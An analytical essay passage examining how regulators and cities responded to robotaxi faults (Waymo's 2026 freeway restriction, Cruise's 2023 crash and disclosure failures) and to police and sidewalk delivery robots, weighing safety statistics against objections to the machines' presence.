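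These were arguably different faults. In April the cars missed signs at closed ramps, and in May they drove between cones, so the May entries don't prove that the April measures failed at their own task. That argument is harder to make for November, because Waymo designed the June repair for construction zones in general, including planned ones. It does apply to the Highway Patrol incident, which showed a separate weakness rather than a failed repair. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and the patrol cars on I-280 were slowing ordinary traffic.

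The DMV also didn't need to show that the repair had done nothing, because a repair could prevent nine entries in ten and still leave some layout of cones that the software misreads. It's hard to estimate from three entries how often this happens, but because the cars share their software, the entries are good evidence that the fault wasn't limited to one car. Another Waymo arriving at the same closure would probably have driven in too.

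### The regulator's case and the company's

The DMV argues that Waymo knew about the fault, had tried to fix it, and was still sending cars into places where people work on foot. The next closure might have a crew standing in the lane. Waymo replies that the cars on U.S. 101 hit nothing and hurt nobody, and Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

The absence of injuries is weak evidence that these entries are safe. If every entry has the same chance of injuring someone, three harmless entries are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any chance up to 63%. Even if none of the 16 known entries since April hurt anyone, the chance could still be as high as 17% per entry, and higher if cars in the same closure don't count as independent trials. "Isolated" is also a poor description of 16 entries on four days.

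How urgent the danger was depends mostly on the unknown chance that an entry injures somebody. The three entries after the late-July return amount to about one a month. At that rate, the fleet would injure one person about every eight years if 1% of entries caused an injury, or about every six months if 17% did. Waymo could narrow that range a great deal by using its sensor recordings to work out how close its cars came to workers and at what speed.

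Waymo could also fairly complain that the DMV offered no comparison with human drivers, who also drive into construction zones. If Waymo's cars did so less often per mile, sending their passengers back to human drivers might put workers in more danger. The two rates should be compared to find out. But Waymo, not the DMV, knows how many closures its cars handled correctly, so it is reasonable to expect the company to provide its own rate before the cars return.

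### Why only freeways

The scope of the order fits the evidence well. The recall defined the defect as driving at speed in freeway construction zones, and speed is what makes entering these zones so dangerous. The favourable injury statistics come from comparisons with human driving off the freeway, so the DMV left Waymo running where the evidence for its safety is best. Its surface-street service continued at more than half a million trips a week. The order hurts riders whose trips get longer and those going to San Francisco International Airport, which Barmann says Waymo can't serve without freeways.

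The DMV could have issued a narrower order, such as keeping the cars away from announced closures or capping their speed near roadwork. But Waymo had already tried similar measures, first in April and again in June, when it improved its handling of planned closures and programmed the cars to slow down inside construction zones. A speed cap near roadwork also depends on the car recognising the roadwork, which is the ability in doubt, while keeping the cars off freeways does not.

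The DMV was right to restrict only freeway driving, though there is an argument for a wider order. The flooded roads suggest that Waymo's repairs have been unreliable on city streets too, and if the underlying problem is how the company tests its fixes, a freeway restriction addresses only part of it. But any harm the flooding and school-bus faults did before July is already included in Waymo's surface-street record, which is still much better than that of human drivers. The DMV did suspend all of Cruise's driverless operations in 2023, but it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, whereas Waymo reported its own fault in a recall.

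Waymo will have difficulty using road miles to get the restriction lifted. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department will review the company's corrective measures and keep the restriction if it finds remaining deficiencies. At one bad day every two months, the fleet would need six months on the freeways without an entry to show, with 95% confidence, that the repair had reduced that rate, and five years to show a tenfold reduction. The three months before 5 November were therefore too short to prove that the June repair had worked, even if they had passed without an entry.

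The cars also can't accumulate those months of driving while the order keeps them off the freeways. Tests aimed at the fault would provide better evidence. Waymo could run the new software on recordings of all 16 entries, build closures on a test track with cones and signs in arrangements the engineers haven't seen, and drive past real roadwork with a specialist ready to brake. The order allows that last test because it doesn't affect the permit for testing with a person in the driver's seat. A few hundred varied closures without an error would be far more convincing than another few million ordinary freeway miles. The DMV's statement doesn't specify how many closures the cars must handle correctly.

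## Cruise in 2023 and the company whose account was doubted

Waymo reported its own freeway fault to federal regulators, so the dispute in 2026 was mainly about whether its repair had worked. Three years earlier, the California DMV had stopped trusting what Cruise told it. When Cruise's staff briefed the department on the crash of 2 October 2023, they didn't mention that the car had dragged an injured woman along the street. The DMV then suspended Cruise, partly because of how the car had behaved and partly because the company had left this out.

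### Trouble in August

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers, allowed Cruise and Waymo to run robotaxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days, about ten Cruise cars stopped working in the middle of a busy street, and another got stuck in newly poured concrete, according to *Cruise Agrees to Reduce Driverless Car Fleet in San Francisco After Crash*. On the night of 17 August, a Cruise car entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire truck. The car's passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as not severe.

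Cruise had a reasonable defence. The truck was in the oncoming lane to get around a red light, and buildings hid it until late. The company pointed out that its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of the year. Hull (2023) reported that the DMV ordered Cruise to halve its fleet, but according to the department's own statement in KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, Cruise had agreed to do so. The company could run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action.

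The August cut limited the harm Cruise's cars could do while officials investigated, but it did not make any car safer. It also shows that the DMV did not automatically suspend a company after a crash with an injury. On 3 October, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the fleet.

### The crash on 2 October

The fullest account is in a filing that Cruise (2024) made to the CPUC. It contains a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors (GM) hired to examine the company's dealings with officials, and an engineering analysis by the consulting firm Exponent.

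At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver and a Cruise car with nobody inside pulled away side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

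The Cruise car hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. By then she had been on the ground in front of the Cruise car for about 0.8 seconds. Its software had lost track of her as she tumbled, and the car began to brake and steer only a quarter of a second before impact, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

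After the impact, the software had to classify the collision to decide whether the car should make an emergency stop and stay there, as for a frontal collision, or pull over out of traffic, as for a side collision. The laser sensors used for this decision detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then began to pull over with her underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map.

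The car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It could have driven up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. It stopped sooner because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

The first impact is therefore very weak evidence against Cruise's cars. The dragging is much stronger evidence, because Exponent judged that an attentive person would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. It was also a common-mode failure, which could recur whenever a person was lying low in front of a Cruise car.

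Cruise's engineers and safety staff saw this quickly, and on the afternoon of 3 October they asked whether the company should ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, refused because of the cars' overall safety record, and the fleet drove for three more weeks with the fault. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He was probably right that it was rare, since Cruise counted it as the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But nobody had been under a car during those earlier miles, so they couldn't show what a car would do in that situation.

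### What officials saw and heard

Cruise knew about the dragging before it met any officials. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineering director who had studied the car's data posted in a company chat channel that the car had moved again after the collision. At 6:28 a.m. employees received a link to a 45-second, nine-camera video that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the day's first briefing.

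Overnight, the communications team had drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team believed this at the time. Senior leaders learned early that morning that it was false but decided not to correct the company's public account. Staff kept giving reporters the statement into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact. The leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise for the crash and left out the Nissan.

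For officials, the plan was to play the 45-second video and answer whatever questions came up. Nobody planned to point out the dragging.

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal regulator | Video failed before the dragging; Cruise did not mention it, then left it out of a written report | 3 October, after the meeting |
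| California DMV and Highway Patrol | Disputed which video they saw; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 13 October, by the DMV's account |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | Saw the full video several times; Cruise confirmed the movement when asked | 3 October, in the meeting |
| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging; Cruise's employee said he offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst swore he did not | 19 October |

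Whether Cruise showed the California DMV the full video at their meeting has never been settled. According to the department's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage "ended with the AV's initial stop", Cruise disclosed no further movement, and officials learned of that movement from another agency. Several Cruise employees who were at the meeting remembered the full video playing at least once, though with connection problems. One colleague agreed with the DMV that it had not played in full. A forensic check of the presenter's computer did not establish which file he had played.

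Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, and that officials may well have been unable to see the end of it. It also called the argument over the video "beside the point", because Cruise indisputably never told the DMV that its car had dragged the woman. That seems right, since whichever account is true, the department left the meeting without knowing the most important fact about the crash.

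Cruise then made things worse by first showing the DMV incomplete footage. On 10 October the agency had asked for complete footage with nine camera views. Three days later Cruise showed it a nine-minute recording with only six views, leaving out the low front cameras that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. Officials asked where the nine-camera video was, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

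In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It blamed bad leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but it interviewed none of the regulators, and Cruise and GM were its clients.

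### Two orders and four legal grounds

The DMV issued two orders on 24 October, one for each permit, and each combined a ground about safety with a ground about disclosure.

The order on Cruise's permit for public service gave two grounds, that "the manufacturer's vehicles are not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented "information related to safety of the autonomous technology". In the order on driverless testing, the California DMV (2023) used a rule for cases where "immediate suspension is required for the safety of persons on a public road" and a rule against any act or omission that makes testing "an unreasonable risk to the public". The omission in question was Cruise's silence on 3 October, so the second rule was applied to a failure to disclose, although it is worded as a safety rule.

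The DMV qualified its claims about the crash, writing that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a collision involves a pedestrian, and that the dragging "may have caused" further injury. Each safety ground could apparently have supported a suspension by itself, but it is unclear whether the DMV would have used them against a company that had explained everything on the first morning.

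Some signs suggest that the DMV would not have gone so far over the dragging alone. In August it had settled for a smaller fleet. On 16 October, three days after it received the full video, one of its officials was still talking about closing out the crash and moving on to Cruise's expansion plan, according to a Cruise employee's message. A week later, a political consultant told Cruise that the DMV was furious because it did not believe it had seen the full video on 3 October. But both reports are second-hand. The DMV also learned of the dragging and of Cruise's silence about it at roughly the same time, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to its decision.

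If the crash had been the only problem, a halt of a few weeks would have been enough. The fault was serious but rarely triggered, and Cruise soon had a software update that it said would have kept the car still. Cruise's silence justified a longer halt, because the DMV could no longer take the company's word that the update worked. For reinstatement, the DMV required Cruise to identify the cause of the crash, show how it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not shared complete, unedited data at the start. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, who could have kept the car still after a collision. A restriction to certain roads, like Waymo's in 2026, would not have been enough, because a car can hit a pedestrian on any street.

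### What an omission is evidence of

A regulator depends on a company for most of what it knows about the company's cars. The DMV depended on Cruise even more than usual after the October crash, because Cruise had decided that the state's written crash report applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was on a deployment permit. That left the DMV with the briefing and the video. If Cruise left the worst part out of its briefing on the worst crash in its history, when officials were certain to look into it, officials had reason to wonder about the hundreds of smaller events that nobody outside the company would ever examine, and about every other figure the company supplied.

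Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that a company is candid, which is odds of 9 to 1. The company then leaves out something important, which an uncandid company is ten times as likely to do as a candid one. The odds fall to 9 to 10, and the regulator's confidence falls to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one omission can reduce trust in a company more than one crash changes an estimate of its crash rate.

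The factor of ten is the weak point because it depends on candid companies seldom making such omissions by accident, and Cruise's omission looks in many ways accidental. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of the failed meeting and showed it repeatedly to San Francisco's officials. Its chief legal officer said he didn't know about the dragging during the DMV meeting, and the paralegal who wrote the first report to NHTSA said he didn't know about it either. People trying to hide the dragging from one agency would be unlikely to have given the evidence to another on the same day.

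Other evidence is harder to explain as confusion. In notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting, the car's second movement is described as the "biggest issue candidly". After the video failed in that meeting, staff marked the question about the movement as not discussed, and nobody called the agency back to explain. Two people told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting, in one account because "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Ten days after the crash, Cruise repeated its first report to NHTSA in a second one and added that there were no updates.

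In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The charge concerned the written report to NHTSA, while Quinn Emanuel's finding rested largely on the spoken briefings, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. Companies also sign agreements accepting responsibility in order to avoid a trial. Still, anyone who cites the January finding that there was no proof of intent should also mention Cruise's admission ten months later.

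The possibility of muddle can be built into the example by splitting the candid companies into careful ones and muddled ones.

| Kind of company (invented numbers) | Belief before | Chance of such an omission | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid and careful | 70% | 2% | 15% |
| Candid but muddled | 20% | 20% | 43% |
| Uncandid | 10% | 40% | 43% |

The regulator still starts 90% sure that the company is candid, and now ends about 57% sure instead of 47%. But its belief that the company is both candid and careful falls from 70% to 15%. Internal confusion is a better defence of Cruise's honesty than of its crash figures, because a company that can't get a known fact from its engineers to its regulators may also miscount its crashes.

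Cruise's important omissions all made it look better, whereas a muddled company would, in theory, make mistakes in both directions. That could happen without a plan if everyone was busy proving that the Nissan was to blame, but a regulator would still have to correct for the bias.

In notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software writer Dan Luu argues that the behaviour it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most big technology companies. If he is right, the omission does less to distinguish Cruise from its competitors, but this would justify trusting the competitors' unaudited figures less rather than trusting Cruise's more.

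### Cruise's own safety figures

Earlier that year, Cruise (2023) had reported that over its first million driverless miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer in which its car was the main cause, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. On 27 September, five days before the crash, Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* raised these figures to 65%, 94% and 74%.

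For the human side of the comparison, researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech recorded 5.6 million miles of driving by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, and estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles. According to *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from Michigan's institute UMTRI, the researchers limited the study to the kind of area where Cruise meant to operate, which makes it a better match than a national average. The benchmark was not fully independent, though. A GM subsidiary owned most of the cars, and Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* discloses that Cruise built the statistical model that combined the data. Cruise also assumed that human drivers were the main cause of half their crashes.

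Cruise produced its side of the comparison by itself. It counted its miles and collisions, judged who had caused each collision, and graded the risk of injury.

Cruise's percentages rest on few crashes. A rate 65% below 64.9 collisions per million miles is about 23 collisions in a million miles, yet Cruise listed 36. It had apparently left out about 13 that it thought a human driver would not have reported or the study's sensors would have missed. The 94% figure implies that Cruise considered itself the main cause of about two collisions. The 74% figure implies about three collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, against roughly 12 for the human drivers. With only three such collisions, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 25% to 95%, even if Cruise judged every crash honestly.

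The claim of fewer collisions overall holds up fairly well despite the October omission. If all 36 collisions are counted, the cars still had 45% fewer than the benchmark, and Cruise would have had to hide another 29 to reach it. Hiding that many would be a much bigger deception than leaving a sentence out of a briefing. The claim about injury risk is more fragile, because it would disappear if Cruise had graded nine of the other 33 collisions too leniently, and outsiders had no way to check those grades.

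Near misses were even easier to overlook. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and listed four incidents, including the October crash. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media.

Cruise's cars probably had fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, at least in their first million miles. Vogt could cite that record in good faith when he refused to ground the fleet. Three weeks later, the DMV had to decide whether to rely on the record when the company had just failed to mention that its car had dragged someone.

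### From suspension to closure

Two or three days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service in every city. It later stopped supervised and manual driving too. Cruise already knew all the important facts about the crash on 3 October, when its leaders decided to keep driving, and it told NHTSA that the new pause was not prompted by any new incident on the road. It wanted to rebuild public trust. The national halt therefore resulted more from the DMV's order and the dispute over disclosure than from anything Cruise had learned about its cars.

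The November recall covered 950 driving systems and concerned the software that had misclassified the collision, so Cruise would have needed it even if its staff had described the dragging at every meeting.

| Consequence | Date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of driverless permits in California | October 2023 | Crash and disclosure |
| Halt in all other cities | October 2023 | Suspension and loss of trust |
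| Recall of 950 driving systems | November 2023 | Crash |
| Departure of the chief executive and other leaders | By December 2023 | Mostly disclosure |
| Loss of 24% of jobs | December 2023 | The halt |
| $112,500 settlement with the CPUC | 2024 | Disclosure |
| $1.5 million NHTSA fine | September 2024 | Disclosure |
| $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement with prosecutors | November 2024 | Disclosure |
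| End of GM's robotaxi funding | December 2024 | Cost, probably hastened by the halt |

Cruise attributed nine of the departures directly to its "deficient response" to the crash. The nine included leaders from its legal, government affairs and safety teams. The chief product officer, the head of communications and Vogt also left.

All three financial penalties were for what Cruise told officials or left out. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the amount of the CPUC's penalty, and *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) gives NHTSA's. With the criminal fine, the total is about $2.1 million. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring Cruise, or at least $2.7 million a day. The penalties were less than one day of those savings, so they can't have had much to do with the closure.

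On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. It did not mention the crash. GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts that building and running a robotaxi business would take "quite a bit of capital" (RetailWire, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*, 2024).

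The timing partly supports GM's account, although GM had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation about capital to one about a dragged pedestrian and a false report. Mathews (2024) reported that for more than a year after the pause, GM's executives kept saying they were committed to Cruise and that its robotaxis would soon return. If the crash or the scandal had been enough to end the business, GM could have ended it in late 2023, when its reputation was at its worst.

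The two explanations also overlap. Cruise spent that year without a driverless ride service while its competitors carried passengers, so the halt probably contributed to the competitive gap that GM gave as a reason for leaving. Cruise could have survived a year's suspension if it had been profitable, but since it wasn't, GM might eventually have closed it even if its cars had never hurt anybody.

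## Police robots and delivery robots that cities withdrew

The disputes over Uber, Waymo and Cruise were largely about how dangerous their cars were, but New York's police gave up a robot dog in 2021 because critics found it creepy and thought it a waste of money. Many of those critics would have objected to the police having it even if it had worked perfectly.

A good enough safety record would answer an *objection to risk*, but even a perfect one would not answer an *objection to presence*, which is about having the machine around, its cost or its purpose. To find out which kind decided a case, you can ask whether proof of a much lower failure rate would have changed the outcome. The answer is always partly a guess, and many people hold both objections.

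### Police robots in New York and San Francisco

New York's police leased a Spot robot dog, made by Boston Dynamics, in 2020 and nicknamed it Digidog. According to Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021), officers used it only a few times, including at a hostage situation in the Bronx and at a public housing building in Manhattan. The backlash was triggered by photographs and videos of the robot at work, not by a malfunction.

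City Council Speaker Corey Johnson and Councilman Ben Kallos subpoenaed records about the robot dog. Police officials responded that they had ended the lease, worth roughly $94,000, on 22 April 2021, according to WGBH's *Creepy robot dog loses job with New York Police Department* (2021). The lease had been due to run until August. John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, said the robot dog had become a "target" in arguments over race and surveillance. He also said that it kept officers out of danger and was cheaper than the robots the force already had. But a spokesperson for the mayor's office called it "creepy, alienating", according to ABC7 New York's *NYPD's 'Digidog' returned, 'put down' after viral outrage*.

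Two years later, the police brought the dog back. A new mayor, Eric Adams, presented it in Times Square in April 2023 alongside a GPS tracker for stolen cars and a cone-shaped security robot, as Fortune (2023) reported. This is about as close as these cases come to an experiment, because the mayor had changed but the type of robot had not. Nobody had made the robot's failure rate an issue in 2021, so a better rate can't explain its return. Critics still objected, and an Associated Press report in Insurance Journal (2023) quotes one who contrasted the spending with New Yorkers' difficulty in getting food stamps.

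The police used the security robot, a K5 made by Knightscope, for a shorter time. They planned to lease it for six months and have it follow a set path with a human partner, according to Route Fifty's *NYPD pilots GPS darts, autonomous patroller and reintroduces robot dog* (2023). It began patrolling the Times Square subway station in September 2023, between midnight and six in the morning. By early February 2024 it was gone, and the police said only that the pilot had finished.

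Civil liberties groups had objected to the K5 as surveillance from the start, so their objections don't explain why the city withdrew it when it did. Its limited usefulness seems a likelier reason. Adams had advertised the robot at about $9 an hour, less than the minimum wage, but that price didn't include the police officer who walked beside it. The robot also couldn't climb the stairs in subway stations. It might have been kept if it had been shown to patrol alone, but a record of never bumping into anyone would probably not have saved it.

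San Francisco's supervisors withdrew permission for police to kill with robots before police had used it. California law requires local approval of police policies on military equipment, and on 29 November 2022 the board voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. The department's robots were unarmed and mostly meant for bomb disposal, but officers could have fitted them with explosives. Civil liberties groups and the three dissenting supervisors led the opposition, and protesters gathered at City Hall. On 6 December the board voted to prohibit lethal use for the time being and returned the question to a committee.

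The first vote and the publicity it received triggered the withdrawal. Supervisor Gordon Mar, who had voted for the policy, said he had become uncomfortable with the precedent and with making state violence more remote. A lower failure rate would not address those concerns and might strengthen them, since police would have more reason to use a robot that kills reliably. Some opponents also feared that officers would kill the wrong person, but data on the robot's reliability would have been little help because the mistake would have been the human operator's.

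Other cities have since taken up the same question. The headline *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (Ritchie, 2026) describes a council session that October. *NYC Council Introduction 871* (New York City Council, 2026), a bill introduced in April, would prohibit armed police robots in New York.

### Chicago's delivery robots

Chicago's sidewalk robots are a harder case because they did have failures, on video, and the city kept them anyway.

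Chicago's city council approved a pilot programme for delivery robots in 2022. The transport department wanted to know whether the robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users," according to a City of Chicago press release (2022). That question covers more than malfunctions, because a working robot can still inconvenience people by being on the sidewalk. Coco Robotics started in late 2024, with a person monitoring every robot remotely. Serve Robotics followed in September 2025 with robots that mostly drive themselves. By spring 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in the city.

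Residents complained well before the famous crashes. Josh Robertson, who lives on the North Side, started a petition to pause Chicago's delivery robot pilot until the city had released data on safety and accessibility, held a public hearing and set clear rules. Signers most often complained about robots blocking the way, such as by stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Those affected included people who used wheelchairs, walkers and crutches.

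In February 2026 both companies wanted to expand across the 1st Ward, and Alderman Daniel La Spata surveyed residents. La Spata (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. He refused the expansion but let Coco keep the small area where it already operated.

On 22 March, a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in West Town. Two days later, a Coco robot did the same in another neighbourhood. Nobody was hurt, but videos of both crashes spread widely.

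The companies' explanations appear in *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), a news article reposted by GRASP Lab, a University of Pennsylvania robotics group. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at once, which was unusual because when one fails the others normally catch it. That is reassuring only if the sensors fail independently. If each missed a pane of glass once in 100 encounters for unrelated reasons, all three would miss it once in a million. But if every sensor misses clean glass on a dull day, having three hardly helps. Both crashes happened under cloud at about 35 degrees Fahrenheit, and Coco said that muted light had made the glass hard to detect. A remote operator then chose to steer Coco's robot through the shelter.

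This looks like a common-mode failure that could recur at any clean shelter, but it is easy to work around. Serve programmed its robots to slow down near bus shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one. Serve later bought an advertisement on the repaired shelter, written as an apology from the robot.

La Spata said "two in seven days is not great" and asked what the city was gaining from the robots. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what needed improvement, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. The pilot continued. In September, a routing error sent several Coco robots onto one stretch of sidewalk at once, and a video of that also went viral. Coco apologised and said it had fixed the fault, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). In October,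 residents filed two class-action lawsuits, unrelated to the crashes, that accuse the companies of illegally collecting biometric data. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reports that by early December, Serve was expanding to South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents.

So the one restriction in Chicago came six weeks before the first crash video, and neither of the later failures produced another.

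### What the injury figures can show

Coco and Serve logged nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in Chicago in 2025 and reported a handful of safety incidents. In one, a 33-year-old man tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus, and said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. The man may be Anthony Jonas, who told CBS News he had stumbled over a robot and needed stitches near his eye.

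One injury in 30,000 miles is 33 per million miles. The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 186, which includes Waymo's estimate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the cities where it operates. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the robots hurt people more or less often than cars do. The injuries also differ in severity, since a robot limited to five miles per hour is much less likely than a car to kill someone.

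Coco pointed out that its robots had travelled more than a million miles without hitting a structure like this before. That is decent evidence that such crashes are rare across its whole business. But the two companies together covered fewer than 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025, so the great majority of Coco's million miles were elsewhere, and they are weaker evidence about the risk to Chicago's glass shelters in March.

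Serve mainly argues that the alternative to its robots is worse. Its Chicago manager said in WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) that without the robot, the same burrito would arrive in a car or truck. Comparing robots with the deliveries they replace is reasonable, but Kashani overstated the case when he said that every robot trip means one less car trip. Some of those meals would have come by bicycle, and some customers would have walked to the restaurant. To test Serve's argument, the city would need to compare injuries per delivery for robots and for the couriers they replace. The city reviews monthly reports from both companies, but in March the petitioners were still asking it to publish safety data.

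### Cities that refused and cities that expanded

Injuries don't seem to have driven these decisions, since delivery robot fleets grew in Los Angeles even though a cyclist there suffered a head injury and a broken collarbone, according to OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* reports that Serve had 500 robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods, up from two neighbourhoods in 2023.

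Toronto banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021. *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots* (Wessling, 2021) reports that Tiny Mile, which ran them there, had already agreed to pause while the council decided. Accessibility advocates had pushed for the ban because even a robot that works as designed is an obstacle to people who have poor sight or use wheelchairs. The town council of Jackson, Wyoming, also gave a reason for its ban that better software would not address. Its streets and sidewalks were too narrow, according to Buckrail's *Town council prohibits automated delivery robots*.

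In Glendale, next to Los Angeles, the press reported a halt that hadn't happened. In spring 2026 the city council voted 3 to 2 to discuss a moratorium on delivery robots at a later meeting. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reported that Serve would have to stop, and the local paper ran Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*, a headline that Crescenta Valley Weekly later corrected. The council didn't adopt an immediate moratorium and chose to develop a citywide pilot. The city's concerns included delivery workers' jobs and crowded sidewalks, while the mayor, who voted no, argued about risk instead, saying that the robots were slow and stopped for pedestrians.

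| Decision | Trigger | Main objections | Would a much lower failure rate have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York ends robot-dog lease, 2021 | Images of the robot in use | Surveillance, policing of poor areas, cost | No |
| San Francisco reverses policy on lethal robots, 2022 | Publicity after the first vote | Police killing by remote control | No |
| New York removes K5, 2024 | End of pilot | Surveillance, little use | Probably not, though greater ability might have |
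| Toronto bans sidewalk robots, 2021 | Proposal before the council | Obstruction, accessibility | Probably not |
| Chicago's 1st Ward refuses expansion, February 2026 | Companies' request to expand | Accessibility, safety, other concerns | Possibly for some residents |
| Chicago keeps its pilot, March 2026 | Two crashes into bus shelters | Safety, obstruction, jobs | No halt to prevent |

The answer is least certain for the 1st Ward. La Spata listed safety among residents' concerns, and a good record might have won some of them over. But residents who "strongly disagreed" would probably have been harder to persuade than undecided ones, and La Spata made his decision before the crashes that would have been the obvious safety argument.

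### Whether residents agreed to the trial

Calling these decisions overreactions assumes that a city should accept a machine unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Many residents would instead want a reason to accept it. Unlike customers, people walking past a delivery robot haven't chosen to deal with it and get nothing from the delivery. Similarly, a homeowner could refuse to let a stranger store furniture on the front steps without proving that someone would trip over it.

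This argument is strongest where officials gave the public no chance to refuse. In *Legal Aid Calls on Watchdogs to Investigate Adams Administration's Rollout* (2023), the Legal Aid Society asked the police department's inspector general to investigate the return of the robot dog and the arrival of the K5, saying the city had not provided the public review and comment required by its law on police surveillance technology. If that is right, the dog's safety record does not answer the complaint. In Chicago, elected representatives did approve the pilot, so the mayor can fairly say that residents agreed to it through them. But they approved it two years before the first robot arrived, so few residents could have known what they were agreeing to.

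The counterargument is that a viral video is a poor measure of what residents want, because views only show how many people watched, and many of them live elsewhere. Bayard Elfvin, whose security camera filmed the West Town crash, said the robots "don't really bother me." Robertson's petition had about 3,700 signatures on 20 March, two days before that crash, and ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026) still reported more than 3,700 on 25 March. Either the videos added few signatures at first or the broadcaster was repeating an old count. Even if every signer lived in Chicago, they would be about one resident in 700.

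La Spata's survey is better evidence than either, although it has a similar weakness. It drew roughly 500 replies, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*, from a ward of some 55,000 people, and those who disliked the robots were surely more likely to reply. Strong opponents outnumbered everyone else by about five to one. If the ward were evenly split, strong opponents must have been five times as likely to reply, which is a large bias, though possible after a contentious public meeting. La Spata's decision left the existing service alone, so it was a modest response to fairly good evidence of what people wanted.

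An objection to a robot's presence still has to be weighed against what other people lose when it is withdrawn. If Miller was right that the robot dog kept officers out of danger, ending the lease increased the risk to officers, though only slightly, because the robot had been used only a few times. Delivery customers also lose a service, and they seldom attend hearings. A random survey of residents that counted customers and wheelchair users separately would measure these interests much better than counting views or signatures.

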